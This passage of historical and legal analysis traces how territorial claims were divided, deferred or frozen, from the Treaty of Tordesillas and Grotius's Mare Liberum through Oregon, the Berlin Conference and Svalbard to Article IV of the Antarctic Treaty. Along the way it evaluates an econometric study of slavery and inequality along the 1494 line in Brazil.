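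In 1777 a large Spanish force took Colonia for the last time, along with the island of Santa Catarina off southern Brazil. King Joseph of Portugal had died that February, and the preface to *Tratado preliminar sobre los límites de los estados* (2003), an edition of the resulting treaty, treats his death as the opening for peace talks. The Treaty of San Ildefonso, signed on 1 October, restored most of the frontier of 1750, but on better terms for Spain, which received Colonia and kept the seven missions. Portugal recovered Santa Catarina and kept the interior of Brazil. It also renounced any claim it might still have under the treaties of 1494 and 1529 to the Philippines, where Legazpi had landed more than two centuries earlier.

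This settlement did not last either. Forces from Brazil seized the missions in 1801, and Portugal kept them. Burkholder notes in *San Ildefonso, Treaty of (1777)* that Brazil did not settle the rest of its boundaries until the twentieth century. The principle of the 1750 treaty outlasted the treaty itself. When Spain's colonies became independent, they adopted a version of uti possidetis under which each new republic inherited its colonial boundaries, including those around land that nobody had occupied.

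### France, England and the Netherlands

Other governments never accepted that two crowns could divide the world between them. In March 1496, less than two years after the Treaty of Tordesillas, Henry VII of England licensed John Cabot to claim any lands unknown to Christians. Henry showed some caution by licensing voyages to the east, west and north but not to the south, where Spain and Portugal were active.

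In 1533 Francis I of France persuaded Pope Clement VII to interpret the bulls of 1493 as covering only lands already known, and the next year he sent Jacques Cartier to Canada. When Spain protested at a later voyage, Francis replied, according to Spanish diplomats, that the sun shone for him as it did for others and that he would like to see the clause in Adam's will that cut him out of his share of the world. The joke had a serious legal point, which was that if God gave the Earth to Adam's descendants in common, anyone who claims half of it should be able to produce a document that everyone else is bound to accept.

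Elizabeth I of England made a similar argument in 1580, when the Spanish ambassador complained about Francis Drake's raids in the Pacific. According to the historian William Camden, she answered that she did not recognise the pope's gift, and that Spaniards did not acquire a country by stopping at a few places, building huts and naming a river or a cape.

Romero García-Aranda argues that rivals could do little at first, but that the treaties became worthless against them once their fleets could match those of Spain and Portugal. Sea power explains most of the timing. French colonists settled in the bay of Rio de Janeiro in 1555, but the Portuguese had expelled them by 1567. The Dutch, who came in greater strength, drove the Portuguese from the Moluccan island of Ambon in 1605 and held much of north-eastern Brazil from 1630 to 1654.

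Diplomats tried to keep these quarrels from spreading to Europe. When France and Spain made peace in 1559, they could not agree about the Indies, so they left the subject out of the treaty and reached only an oral understanding that violence beyond certain lines in the Atlantic would not break the peace in Europe. Spain later recognised in writing the possessions of rivals outside the 1494 agreement, but only after they had taken and held territory. It recognised the Dutch possessions overseas in 1648 and the English ones in America in 1670.

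### Grotius's case against the Portuguese title

The fullest legal attack on the division was Hugo Grotius's *Mare Liberum* (The Free Sea). In February 1603 a Dutch captain captured a Portuguese ship, the *Santa Catarina*, near Singapore, and its cargo sold for a fortune. The Dutch East India Company, which wanted to trade in Asia, asked Grotius, a young lawyer, to defend the seizure. He published one chapter of his defence anonymously as *Mare Liberum* in 1609, while the Dutch were negotiating a truce with Spain, whose king still ruled Portugal. His argument has six steps.

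1. Every nation may travel to every other and trade with it. Nature gave no country everything it needs, so people must be free to exchange what they have. Anyone who wants to shut others out has to prove a special right.
2. Discovery cannot supply that right, because a discoverer gains title only to things without an owner. Java, Ceylon and the Moluccas had their own kings and laws when the Portuguese arrived, and the Portuguese traded there with those kings' permission.
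3. Even where land has no owner, seeing it is not enough, and the discoverer must take possession. In most of the places they claimed, the Portuguese had not done so.
4. The pope could not give the Portuguese what they lacked. He is not the temporal lord of the world, he cannot give away what he does not own, and he has no authority over people outside the Church. If he acted only as an arbitrator between Spain and Portugal, his decision binds those two and nobody else.
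5. The Portuguese could not claim most of the Indies by conquest, because they had fought no war with most of the peoples there and had no just cause for one.
6. Nobody can own the ocean between Europe and Asia. No one can fence it in, and one ship's passage leaves as much sea for the next. Long use does not change this, since time cannot create property in something that nobody is able to own.

Grotius concluded that the Dutch could sail and trade in the Indies, and fight anyone who stopped them. His argument that an agreement between Spain and Portugal could not bind the Dutch needs the fewest assumptions, since even a reader who thinks the pope had every right to arbitrate can accept it. The arbitrator in the *Island of Palmas* case relied on the same rule in 1928.

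Much of the dispute was about the first step. The Portuguese friar Serafim de Freitas replied in 1625 that the pope could reserve voyages to one prince when the spread of Christianity required it. The Dutch also struggled to follow their own principle. In 1613 English negotiators quoted *Mare Liberum* to a delegation that included Grotius, because the Dutch East India Company was now keeping English traders out of the Moluccas. Grotius answered that the local rulers had signed exclusive contracts with the Dutch. This was consistent with his second step, since rulers who own their country can choose their customers, but rulers often did not sign such contracts freely. In 1621 the company accused the people of the Banda Islands of breaking theirs, and killed, enslaved or drove out almost the entire population.

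### The peoples inside the division

Grotius took much of his case against the papal title from lectures that the Spanish theologian Vitoria gave in 1539. Spain had been using that title against the people it conquered. From 1513, its captains were supposed to read a text called the *Requerimiento* aloud before attacking. It said that the pope had granted the listeners' country to the Spanish crown, and threatened them with war and slavery if they did not submit. Martín Fernández de Enciso, who also estimated the line's position, claimed to have explained the text to two chiefs of the Cenú, in what is now Colombia. By his account, they answered that the pope must have been drunk to give away what was not his, and that the king who asked for it must be mad.

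Vitoria reached much the same conclusion by scholastic argument. He held that the pope has no civil power over the whole world, and could not pass it to a king if he had it. The pope's power in worldly matters extends only as far as spiritual purposes require, and he has none over unbelievers. The Americans therefore did no wrong by refusing to recognise his authority, and their refusal gave Spain no ground for war. Vitoria added that discovery gave Spain no better claim to America than the Americans would have had to Spain if they had sailed there first. In November 1539 Charles V ordered the head of Vitoria's priory to stop his friars from discussing the subject.

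The argument protected the Americans less than it first appears to, because Vitoria also thought that foreigners had a right to travel, trade and preach, and that Spain could use force against peoples who blocked them. A captain could use this part of his lectures as a pretext for an attack. Vitoria also accepted that the pope could entrust missions in America to Spain alone and keep other Christians out.

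The inhabitants had no part in negotiating any of the treaties between 1494 and 1777, but the division helped determine which crown's laws and traders reached them. Spain's New Laws of 1542 restricted the enslavement of native people, at least on paper, while raiders from São Paulo continued to hunt them well into Spain's half. The consequences were larger still for Africans. Portugal had the West African coast and what became a large sugar colony directly across the ocean. Almost half of the roughly 10.7 million captives who survived the crossing to the Americas landed in Brazil.

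### Slavery and inequality on either side of the line

*Tordesillas, Slavery and the Origins of Brazilian Inequality* (Laudares and Valencia Caicedo, 2023) compares places on either side of the line in present-day Brazil to see whether slavery made later generations more unequal. Simply comparing regions that had many slaves with regions that had few cannot answer this, because planters took slaves to places with gold or good soil, which might have become unequal anyway.

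Their method, a regression discontinuity design, uses a boundary that people drew for unrelated reasons. Rainfall, soil and distance from the coast change gradually as one crosses it. If an outcome jumps exactly at the boundary, something about the boundary probably caused the jump. In its simplest form the model is

Y = α + τD + βX + ε

where Y is the outcome in a municipality, such as its share of slaves, D is 1 east of the line and 0 west of it, X stands for features such as climate, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The researchers want to know τ, the size of the jump. For their main estimates they also let the outcome vary with distance, fitting a separate trend on each side and measuring the gap between the two where they reach the line.

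The study placed the line at 48°42′ W and used the Brazilian census of 1872, the last to count slaves before abolition in 1888, together with incomes from the 2010 census. One variant, called a "donut", left out places close to the line because nobody knows exactly where it ran. The study gives the gap as one degree, or about 73 km, on each side, although a degree at the equator is about 111 km.

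Slaves made up a larger share of the population on the Portuguese side. The difference at the line is about 5 percentage points in the January 2023 text and 3% in Laudares and Valencia Caicedo's June 2023 abstract. Income inequality is also higher on the Portuguese side today. Its Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), is higher by about 0.04, or 8% of the national average. Average income hardly differs between the two sides. The gap between black and white households is wider on the Portuguese side, and black residents there fare worse in schooling and employment.

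It is puzzling that a line the Portuguese ignored could have this effect. All the municipalities in the study are in Brazil, and Portuguese settlers founded most of those on the "Spanish" side too, so the study does not compare two empires. Perhaps the line mattered early, before the settlers crossed it. In the 1530s the Portuguese crown divided the coast into strips that ran inland as far as the line and granted them to private lords. The oldest town in the study's eastern zone dates from 1534 and the oldest in the western zone from 1635, so plantation slavery had a century's head start in the east. But the study also found no jump in the founding dates of towns near the line, which counts against this explanation. The study notes that diplomats continued to invoke the line, and that Spain was still accusing Portuguese surveyors of violating it in 1800, but diplomatic complaints would not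 have changed where plantations were located.

Coffee offers a rival explanation. In 1872 the great slave-worked coffee estates were around Rio de Janeiro and in the nearby Paraíba valley, and according to the paper itself, coffee reached western São Paulo only around the 1880s. The line used in the paper runs through São Paulo state, so part of the jump may reflect how far coffee growing had spread by the time of the census. The paper reports that land on the two sides is equally suitable for coffee, which rules out a difference in soil but not one in timing.

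They found that the result also holds with a narrower gap or none, with samples reaching 200, 500 or 1,000 km from the line, with curved instead of straight trends, and when comparing only places in the same state or along the same stretch of the line. A tax census of 1873 also shows the jump in slavery, and the censuses of 1991 and 2000 show the jump in inequality. To check whether Portuguese culture was responsible instead of slavery, they examined the part of Brazil that the Dutch once held. They found no jump in slavery or inequality at its border, but the Dutch stayed for only 24 years, perhaps too briefly to have a separate effect.

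In one of these checks, the authors moved the line to 45°17′ W, another scholarly estimate, and the effects shrank but remained. They count this in their favour, but it could also count against them. A real boundary should produce a jump in one place, and similar jumps some 350 km apart suggest a broad decline in slavery from the coast to the interior. Their best reply is that when they tested all possible positions, the effect on inequality was close to its largest at the line they chose.

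The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If 3 percentage points more slaves in the 1872 population raised today's Gini index by 0.04, each point added about 0.013. Slaves were 15.2% of Brazil's population that year, so a linear projection would attribute 0.20 of an average Gini of 0.484 to slavery. Without slavery, Brazil would be about as equal as Denmark. The January estimate of 5 points implies a more believable 0.12. The projection is crude because the 1872 count omits many people already freed, but it suggests that slavery was not the only difference across the line.

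Economists have also criticised this whole family of studies, which trace modern conditions to distant events. Morgan Kelly examined 27 of them in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places resemble each other, so a thousand municipalities provide much less independent evidence than a thousand separate experiments. When Kelly replaced the historical cause with artificial, geographically patterned noise, the noise often explained the modern outcome at least as well. Laudares and Valencia Caicedo report standard errors that allow for resemblance between neighbours, which answers part of this objection. The historian Gareth Austin objects instead that such work compresses history by jumping from an early cause to a modern result. This criticism applies less to the Brazilian study, because Laudares and Valencia Caicedo also examine the 1920 census, where they find more manufacturing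 and more coffee on the Portuguese side.

The estimate has fallen over time. The blog Urban Demographics (2017) reported an earlier version of the study, written with Thomas Fujiwara, in which slavery explained about 20% of Brazil's income inequality. In his slides *Origins of Latin American Inequality*, Valencia, who co-wrote the study, concludes from repeating other studies that the usual historical measures seldom shift inequality much. As of 18 November 2026, EconPapers' *Details about Felipe Valencia Caicedo* listed the study only as a 2023 working paper, with no journal version.

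The evidence that slavery left Brazil more unequal is stronger than the evidence that the line of 1494 determined where slavery took hold. If the line did have that effect, it was probably in the first decades of settlement, when the Portuguese still built their towns and plantations on their own side. The two crowns abolished the line by treaty in 1750, but this could not undo the patterns of settlement that had developed along it.

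## Joint use and effective occupation, 1818 to 1920

In 1818 Britain and the United States opened the Oregon Country to the people of both countries and postponed the question of who owned it. The region stretched from the Rocky Mountains to the Pacific between 42° N and 54°40′ N. Spain and Portugal, by contrast, had divided their ocean before either could settle it.

### Oregon, 1818 to 1846

Both governments had respectable claims. The American captain Robert Gray had entered the Columbia River in 1792, and the explorers Lewis and Clark had wintered near its mouth in 1805–06. British naval officers had charted much of the coast, and British fur traders had built posts inland. In the 1818 talks the Americans offered to run the border along the 49th parallel to the ocean, but Britain wanted it to follow the Columbia. The dispute was mainly over the land between the river and the parallel,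 which is now much of Washington State.

On 20 October 1818, Britain and the United States signed a convention that left the whole Oregon country "free and open" to both for ten years. Article 3, which Hansard printed the following March, included a without-prejudice clause much like the one in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. The convention deferred the dispute but, unlike the Antarctic Treaty, did not stop anyone from building up a claim while it lasted.

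In 1827 the two governments extended the arrangement indefinitely, and either could end it on twelve months' notice. By then Spain and Russia had given up their claims to the region.

For most of this period the British Hudson's Bay Company dominated the region from its depot at Fort Vancouver, on the north bank of the Columbia. The company expected to lose the land south of the river, so it had little reason to conserve the beaver there. It told its trappers to strip the Snake River basin of beaver so that American trappers would have no reason to come.

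In 1840 fewer than 200 Americans lived in Oregon. The historian John Unruh estimated that about 125 people arrived overland in 1842, 875 in 1843, 1,475 in 1844 and 2,500 in 1845. Some later moved on to California, but by the end of 1845 Oregon had roughly 5,000 Americans and fewer than 1,000 British subjects, many of them French Canadians who had worked for the company. The company had tried to compete in 1841 by bringing about 120 colonists from the Red River, in present-day Manitoba, to farm north of the Columbia, but within two years most had left for the better soil of the Willamette Valley, south of the river.

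The settlers also set up a provisional government, which the convention had not provided, after a vote in 1843 at Champoeg, in the Willamette Valley. It registered land claims, and in 1845 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to pay taxes to it.

Some American politicians saw early on that delay favoured the United States. Senator John C. Calhoun opposed a bill to occupy Oregon in 1843 because "time is acting for us", and recommended "a wise and masterly inactivity". President James Polk, who was less patient, had won the 1844 election on a platform that claimed all of Oregon. In April 1846 Congress authorised him to give the year's notice required to end joint occupation. Lord Aberdeen, the British foreign secretary, then offered a border at the 49th parallel, with all of Vancouver Island going to Britain. The two countries signed a treaty on 15 June.

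The arrival of American settlers by wagon probably did not decide the border. Nearly all of them lived south of the Columbia, on land that Britain had been willing to concede for decades. The first substantial American party in the area actually in dispute, about thirty people, arrived only in late 1845. The United States also ended up with slightly less than it had offered to accept in 1818, since a straight line along the 49th parallel would have given it the southern tip of Vancouver Island.

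The settlers probably mattered in a less direct way. In 1924 the historian Frederick Merk argued that they made the Hudson's Bay Company fear for its stores at Fort Vancouver, leading it to move its main depot to Vancouver Island in 1845. British ministers could then tell their critics that the Columbia was no longer vital. Aberdeen had other reasons to settle, including a declining fur trade and a wish for good relations with an important trading partner, and Polk had just gone to war with Mexico. Migration made it impossible to keep deferring a settlement and weakened Britain's reasons for holding out, but the border was a compromise that had been under discussion for 28 years.

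The agreement kept the peace between the two states but did much less for the people who already lived there. Epidemics of fever that began in 1830 killed most of the native population of the lower Columbia and the Willamette Valley, which is one reason the settlers found so much open land. In 1850 Congress began granting farms in Oregon before it had ratified any treaty to buy the land from its inhabitants.

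### The Berlin rules for African coasts

Forty years after the Oregon migration, European governments tried to set a common standard for new claims at the Berlin Conference, which met from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. They invited no African ruler. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, fourteen states took part and aimed to agree on free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the great rivers.

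Two articles of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* dealt with new claims. Under Article 34, a state that took possession of land on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, had to notify the other signatories so that they could object. Under Article 35, the signatories accepted a duty to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where it applied, freedom of trade and transit. This duty is the source of the popular belief that the conference made effective occupation a legal requirement throughout Africa.

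The articles covered very little, since they applied only to future acquisitions on the coasts, most of which European states had already claimed. Article 35 did not mention protectorates. Britain had insisted on this omission because it wanted to keep rivals out of places it did not want to pay to govern. The signatories did not define how much authority was sufficient or appoint anyone to judge it. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that governments later made numerous claims to land in the interior without showing that they occupied it.

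Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914. The race for territory had begun before the Berlin Conference met, although the usual account is that the conference's rule on effective occupation set it off by rewarding haste. Germany had already declared protectorates in South West Africa, Togo and Cameroon during 1884. On 27 February 1885, the day after the conference closed, the German emperor took a large area of East Africa under his protection, based on a few treaties that the adventurer Carl Peters had collected from local chiefs in a few weeks. The area was inland, so the new articles did not apply, and no German was governing it.

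Several historians think the Berlin Conference's reputation is undeserved. Sybil Crowe, who wrote a diplomatic history of it in 1942, considered its importance much exaggerated. Simon Katzenellenbogen made the same point about Africa's borders in the title of a 1996 essay, *It Didn't Happen at Berlin*. Most of the borders came from later bargains in which pairs of governments divided the interior into spheres of influence that neither had occupied. These bargains were closer to the Treaty of Tordesillas than to effective occupation.

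The rule did have some influence as an argument. In the late 1880s Portugal claimed a belt of territory across Africa, from Angola to Mozambique, relying partly on centuries-old exploration. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, replied in 1887 that Britain could not recognise Portuguese sovereignty where Portugal had too few people to keep order. Portugal answered, correctly, that the Berlin rule applied only to coasts. In January 1890 Britain sent an ultimatum, and Portugal withdrew. Britain had resisted a strict rule at Berlin and then used a stricter one against a weaker state, so the case is better evidence of British power than of the General Act's influence. In the 1928 Palmas case, Max Huber held that the duty to notify other states, adopted for Africa in 1885, did not automatically apply elsewhere.

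### Svalbard, where one state owns and all may use

Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago once called Spitsbergen, lies about 650 km north of mainland Norway. The Dutch explorer Willem Barentsz discovered it in 1596, and whalers from several countries fought over its waters in the seventeenth century. When the whales became scarce, governments lost interest and began treating the islands as terra nullius. Companies began mining coal there around 1900 and needed someone to register their claims and settle their disputes.

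Norway, Sweden and Russia first tried to set up a government for Svalbard without giving any state sovereignty over it. As Øystein Jensen, a Norwegian legal scholar, recounts in *The Svalbard Treaty and Norwegian Sovereignty* (2020), their 1910 draft kept the islands as terra nullius under a commission whose chairmanship would rotate among the three. Germany wanted more influence, Russia would not allow it, and the United States disliked the model. Conferences in 1912 and 1914 failed to resolve these disagreements before the First World War began.

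At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, Norway changed its proposal and asked for sovereignty over Spitsbergen, offering to let other countries' citizens go on hunting, fishing and mining there. Sweden and the Netherlands would have preferred Norway to govern on behalf of the League of Nations. The great powers' commission chose sovereignty, citing Norway's interests in the islands, its proximity to them and the advantage of a definitive solution. It helped Norway that Germany and Russia, whose quarrel had blocked the earlier talks, had no seats on the commission, because Germany had lost the war and the Allies recognised no Russian government.

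Under Article 1 of *The Svalbard Treaty* (1920), the parties recognise Norway's "full and absolute sovereignty", subject to the rest of the text. Most of the rest limits what Norway may do with it:

- Citizens of all parties may fish, hunt, mine and trade on equal terms with Norwegians, and nobody may have a monopoly.
- Norway may spend taxes raised on the islands only on the islands, and may charge no more than 1% on exported minerals.
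- Norway may not build a naval base or fortifications, and nobody may use the islands for "warlike purposes".
- Anyone with an older claim to land had to submit it for a ruling, and claims that their holders did not submit lapsed for good.

Norway may also protect wildlife, as long as its rules apply equally to everyone. Any state may join the treaty, and 44 have done so. The Soviet Union, which did not help draft it, recognised Norway's sovereignty in 1924 and joined in 1935.

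Under this arrangement, settling the land did not strengthen a country's claim to own it. In 1990 about 2,400 people lived in the Soviet mining towns on Svalbard, twice as many as in the Norwegian settlements. A similar majority in Oregon had put pressure on the rival claimant, but the Soviet majority gave Moscow no better title to Svalbard. Jensen finds only one real challenge to Norway's sovereignty, in 1944, when the Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed joint rule of the archipelago and asked for Bear Island. Norway negotiated at first, then refused in 1947 with American and British encouragement.

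Both governments still act as though the number of residents matters. Norway has subsidised its settlements for decades, partly to counterbalance the Russian ones. Its last coal mine there stopped production in June 2025. Percival (2026), in *Putin Orders Development of Russian Settlements on NATO Territory*, reports that the population of the two Russian towns rose from 297 in January 2025 to 419 in July 2026, while the population of the main Norwegian settlements fell slightly, to 2,504. On 26 November 2026 President Vladimir Putin approved an Arctic strategy that calls for further development of the Russian towns and drops an earlier reference to cooperating with Norway. Russia cannot gain the islands under the treaty by settling people there, but the residents would be useful to it if the treaty collapsed.

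### The seabed around Svalbard

The most valuable dispute concerns an area the negotiators of 1920 did not consider. They guaranteed equal fishing and hunting rights on the islands and in their "territorial waters", then a strip a few miles wide. Beyond it lay the high seas, where anyone could fish. Since then, the law of the sea has given coastal states exclusive rights over fishing out to 200 nautical miles and over the resources of the continental shelf, the seabed that extends from their coasts. Norway holds that these new rights around Svalbard belong to it alone. Iceland, the Netherlands, Russia, Spain and the United Kingdom have indicated that the treaty's limits apply there too, according to Jensen, while Canada and Finland have supported Norway.

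The question reached Norway's highest court through a dispute over snow crabs, which live on the seabed. Norway licenses only Norwegian vessels to catch them, and it refused a permit to a Latvian company, SIA North Star. The company argued that Norway has rights over this seabed only because it owns the islands, so the conditions on its ownership should extend to the seabed. Otherwise, the company said, Norway would have more freedom far out at sea than in the waters next to the shore, which it called absurd.

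The Supreme Court of Norway, sitting with fifteen justices, ruled against the company in *HR-2023-491-P* (2023). The court reasoned that in 1920 "territorial waters" meant the belt of sea under a state's sovereignty, and that guaranteeing access farther out would have been pointless because everyone already had it. The signatories could have demanded equal rights to all future resources, but they listed particular activities instead. The oddity the company complained of came from later changes in the law, and the court thought only a new agreement among the parties could correct it.

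The court's reading of the treaty's wording is strong, but its answer on fairness is weaker. The court accepted that the treaty's aim of an "equitable regime" could support the company. The other signatories gave up any chance of owning the islands in return for equal access to what was valuable at the time, and Norway now has sole use of something that may prove more valuable. The ruling also comes from a court of one of the parties, and other states need not accept it. Mealey's reported in *ICSID Rejects Latvian Snow Crab Investors’ Claims Against Norway* (2024) that an international tribunal dismissed a separate claim by Latvian investors, but it was for damages under an investment treaty. The Svalbard Treaty has no procedure for settling disputes, so the disagreement can continue indefinitely.

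In practice, Norway has softened its position on fishing. It allows Russian and some other foreign vessels to fish in the 200-mile zone. According to *Arctic Geopolitics*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia denies Norway's right to create the zone, but Russian crews generally accept Norwegian inspections.

Equal access has also caused trouble on land. On 2 September 2026 the governor of Svalbard seized a Russian state-owned ship, the *Professor Molchanov*, at the Russian town of Barentsburg. A Norwegian court had allowed the Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz to pursue Russian assets to collect compensation Russia owed it for property taken in Crimea. The Russian mining company on Svalbard thought the seizure might violate the treaty. Jensen answered that the treaty promises equal treatment, not immunity from Norwegian law (quoted in Bye, *Russian Ship Arrested on Svalbard*, 2026).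 Norway had the legal power to cut a supply line but decided it was safer not to use it. Sixteen days after seizing the ship, it restricted the seizure of goods and ships that the settlements need, as Nilsen reports in *Norway makes it harder for Ukraine to seize Russian ships at Svalbard* (2026).

### Waiting when settlement is cheap

Deferring a territorial dispute suits both sides only if neither expects to gain much on the other in the meantime. In Oregon, families arriving by wagon could shift the balance at no cost to their government, and the notice clause of 1827 let the side that was gaining choose when to end the arrangement. Britain would have done best to agree on a border early. It rejected the 49th parallel in the 1820s, when it could have gotten something in return for agreeing, and accepted much the same line in 1846 under threat of a crisis.

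Requiring effective occupation still favours the faster side. Where states do not enforce the requirement, as in the African interior, governments need only a treaty form and a map to make a claim, and they will make as many claims as they can.

The Svalbard negotiators avoided both difficulties by settling ownership first and leaving the islands open for other countries to use. That required an owner whom the other powers trusted more than they trusted one another. Norway was small, nearby and neutral in the First World War, but even so it could not get agreement while Germany and Russia were both taking part in the negotiations.

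## The Antarctic freeze on sovereignty claims, 1908 to 2026

In 1959 twelve governments put off deciding who owned Antarctica. Unlike Britain and the United States in Oregon, they agreed that nothing anyone did on the continent in the meantime would count towards a claim. Three of them had spent the previous fifteen years building huts, removing each other's plaques and sending warships to strengthen their claims to one peninsula.

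### Seven claims and an unclaimed sector

Britain made the first formal claim in 1908, chiefly to license and tax whalers. Its officials described the area so loosely that the literal wording included the southern tip of South America, and they corrected it in 1917. Six other states followed with claims. France based its claim on a landing in 1840. Norway, which wanted to keep Antarctic waters open to its whalers, annexed Queen Maud Land on 14 January 1939, five days before a German expedition reached the pack ice.

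| Claimant | Year of main claim | Sector |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1908 | 20° W to 80° W |
| New Zealand | 1923 | 160° E to 150° W |
| France | 1924 | 136° E to 142° E |
| Australia | 1933 | 45° E to 160° E, except the French sector |
| Norway | 1939 | 20° W to 45° E |
| Chile | 1940 | 53° W to 90° W |
| Argentina | 1946 | 25° W to 74° W |

Most of these sectors are wedges that narrow to a point at the South Pole. No state has claimed the mainland between 90° W and 150° W, a sixth of the circle. The British, Argentine and Chilean wedges all overlap between 53° W and 74° W, an area that includes nearly all of the Antarctic Peninsula. *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic*, a survey published in 1964, describes the Peninsula as the warmest, most accessible and most coveted part of the continent.

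Argentina and Chile trace their rights to the 1490s, when, they argue, the papal bulls and the Treaty of Tordesillas gave Spain the far south of its half of the world. They say that Charles V granted the land beyond the Strait of Magellan to a conquistador in 1539, and that the republics inherited it under uti possidetis. Britain relied instead on effective occupation. In notes of February 1948, which *Polar Record* printed as *Antarctic Claims*, it cited "innumerable acts of occupation and administration". Neither case is strong, because nobody had seen Antarctica when Spain made its grant, and for decades Britain's administration consisted mostly of regulating whalers on the offshore islands.

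The United States sent more explorers than most of the claimants but never claimed any land. Its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, held in 1924 that discovery gives no title unless settlement follows. The United States therefore recognised nobody's claim, while reserving whatever rights its own explorers had earned. The Soviet Union later took the same position, citing a Russian expedition that sighted the continent in 1820. In 1950 it announced that it would not accept any agreement made without it.

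Both superpowers had reasons to claim land and reasons to hold back. In the mid-1950s Australia suggested that the United States make a claim to push the Soviet Union out. According to an American paper in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*, a claim would improve the American legal position but might prompt the Soviet Union to make its own claim rather than leave.

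### Warships, a lawsuit and Chile's proposal

From 1943 Britain built small bases on and around the Peninsula, at first in secret. Argentina and Chile sent naval expeditions there in the summers of 1946–47 and 1947–48, and in February 1948 Argentina sent eight warships. The three governments then told one another that they foresaw no need to send warships south of 60° S in the coming season, apart from routine movements. They repeated the statement every year until the treaty took effect.

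Small parties on shore continued to clash. On 1 February 1952 Argentine servicemen at Hope Bay, at the tip of the Peninsula, fired warning shots at a British group, and Britain sent a warship that put marines ashore. In February 1953 British marines landed on Deception Island, seized two Argentine sailors and destroyed their hut and an empty Chilean one nearby. In 1955 Britain filed cases against Argentina and Chile at the International Court of Justice, but both countries rejected the Court's jurisdiction, and it closed the cases in March 1956.

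In 1948 the United States proposed joint rule of Antarctica. The American ambassador in Santiago, Claude Bowers, reported Chile's refusal in a telegram filed as *800.014 Antarctic/10–848*. The Chilean government pointed to the failure of joint rule on Spitsbergen (now Svalbard), and thought its relationship to the Antarctic south of it was much the same as Norway's to those islands. Instead, it offered a declaration that, for five years or more while governments studied a final solution, new bases and expeditions would not strengthen anyone's claim. The foreign minister told Bowers that no Chilean government could abandon its claim without a serious collision with public opinion.

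Scientists tried out a similar rule before diplomats adopted one, during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries operated more than 55 stations in Antarctica during the programme. Argentina and Chile stated that the work would give nobody territorial rights. The Americans built a station at the South Pole, where six of the claims met, and the Soviet Union built several in Australia's sector.

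The programme also made a permanent agreement more urgent, because the Soviet Union said it would keep its stations after the year ended. Beck, a historian of Antarctic diplomacy, quotes a *New York Times* warning that the Russians must not turn the region into "a kind of Antarctic Albania". President Dwight Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. Their representatives held sixty preparatory meetings from June 1958, opened a formal conference in Washington on 15 October 1959, and signed the treaty on 1 December.

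According to the Office of the Historian's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, the American delegation was to sign the treaty only if it included "freezing" the legal status quo and gave the United States an effective right to inspect everything in Antarctica. The seven claimants and the Soviet Union also had to join. If any of these eight had stayed out, it could have kept building its case for sovereignty while the others could not.

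### What Article IV freezes

The negotiators dealt with sovereignty in Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), which combines a without-prejudice clause with a ban on new claims. It contains five rules:

1. No state gives up an existing claim by signing. This reassured the seven claimants.
2. No state gives up or weakens any basis it may have for a claim. This reassured the United States and the Soviet Union, which had explored but not claimed.
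3. Signing does not affect whether a state recognises another's claim. Belgium, Japan and South Africa, which had no claims, did not have to accept anyone else's.
4. Nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force can serve as a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, or create any right of sovereignty.
5. No state may make a new claim, or enlarge an old one, while the treaty is in force.

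The fourth rule suspends the requirement of effective occupation that Max Huber applied in the *Island of Palmas* case, so a state cannot strengthen its claim by staying in Antarctica. The word "denying" also protects a state that does very little there, because its rivals cannot use its absence against it. For example, Australia can keep its claim to 42% of the continent without policing it.

The Antarctic Treaty's wording is less clear about what would happen if the treaty ended. Read literally, it means that activity carried out while the treaty is in force can never support a sovereignty claim, even afterwards. But a state that no longer considered itself a party might argue that this rule no longer applied, and any court would find it hard to ignore decades of continuous presence. This uncertainty gives governments a reason to keep investing in stations that have no legal value today.

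The ban on enlarging claims has also left room for argument. Norway did not define the southern limit of Queen Maud Land in 1939, partly because it disliked wedge-shaped claims running to the Pole. In 2015 it said its claim could be read as reaching the Pole. Norway treated this as an interpretation of the old claim, and other governments did not challenge it. A similar statement from one of the three states competing for the Peninsula would probably have caused more trouble.

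### One station and three claimants

China's Great Wall Station shows why states with incompatible positions could all accept the freeze. China opened it in February 1985 on King George Island, at about 59° W, on land that Argentina, Britain and Chile all claim.

Under the ordinary law of territory, the station would have been evidence of Chinese occupation. Each claimant would have had to protest or evict the Chinese, because silence might later count as consent. If Chile had offered China a permit instead, Argentina and Britain would have objected that Chile had no right to issue one.

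Under Article IV, China needed nobody's permission for the station and gained no title through it. Chile, Argentina and Britain could each go on regarding the Chinese as visitors to their own territory, while China could regard the island as belonging to no one. The Conversation's *The Antarctic Treaty is turning 60 years old in a changed world* notes that, in practice, states that reject the claims are free to do research in the claimed areas. The four governments agree that the station may be there but do not have to agree on why.

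In return, the claimants gave up most of what an owner can normally do. Chile cannot charge China rent or make it leave, and it cannot apply Chilean law to everyone on the island without causing a dispute. Under Article VIII, inspectors and scientists on exchange visits are subject only to their own country's jurisdiction. The negotiators could not agree on a rule for anyone else. If a tourist assaulted someone near the station, several states might assert jurisdiction, and the treaty would require them only to consult.

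Some claimants have acted as though having people in Antarctica still strengthened their claims. In 1978 Argentina arranged for a child to be born at its base at Hope Bay, where its men had fired on the British in 1952. In 1984 Chile opened a village with a school on King George Island. Under Article IV neither the birth nor the school strengthens a claim, and like the Russian towns on Svalbard, they would matter only if the treaty collapsed.

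### Demilitarisation, inspection and unanimity

A freeze on claims would have achieved little if one side could fortify the land. Article I therefore bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although armed forces may carry supplies and support research. Argentina proposed a complete ban on nuclear explosions. The United States wanted to forbid only explosions conducted without notice and consultation, but it accepted the complete ban when the Soviet Union and Chile backed Argentina.

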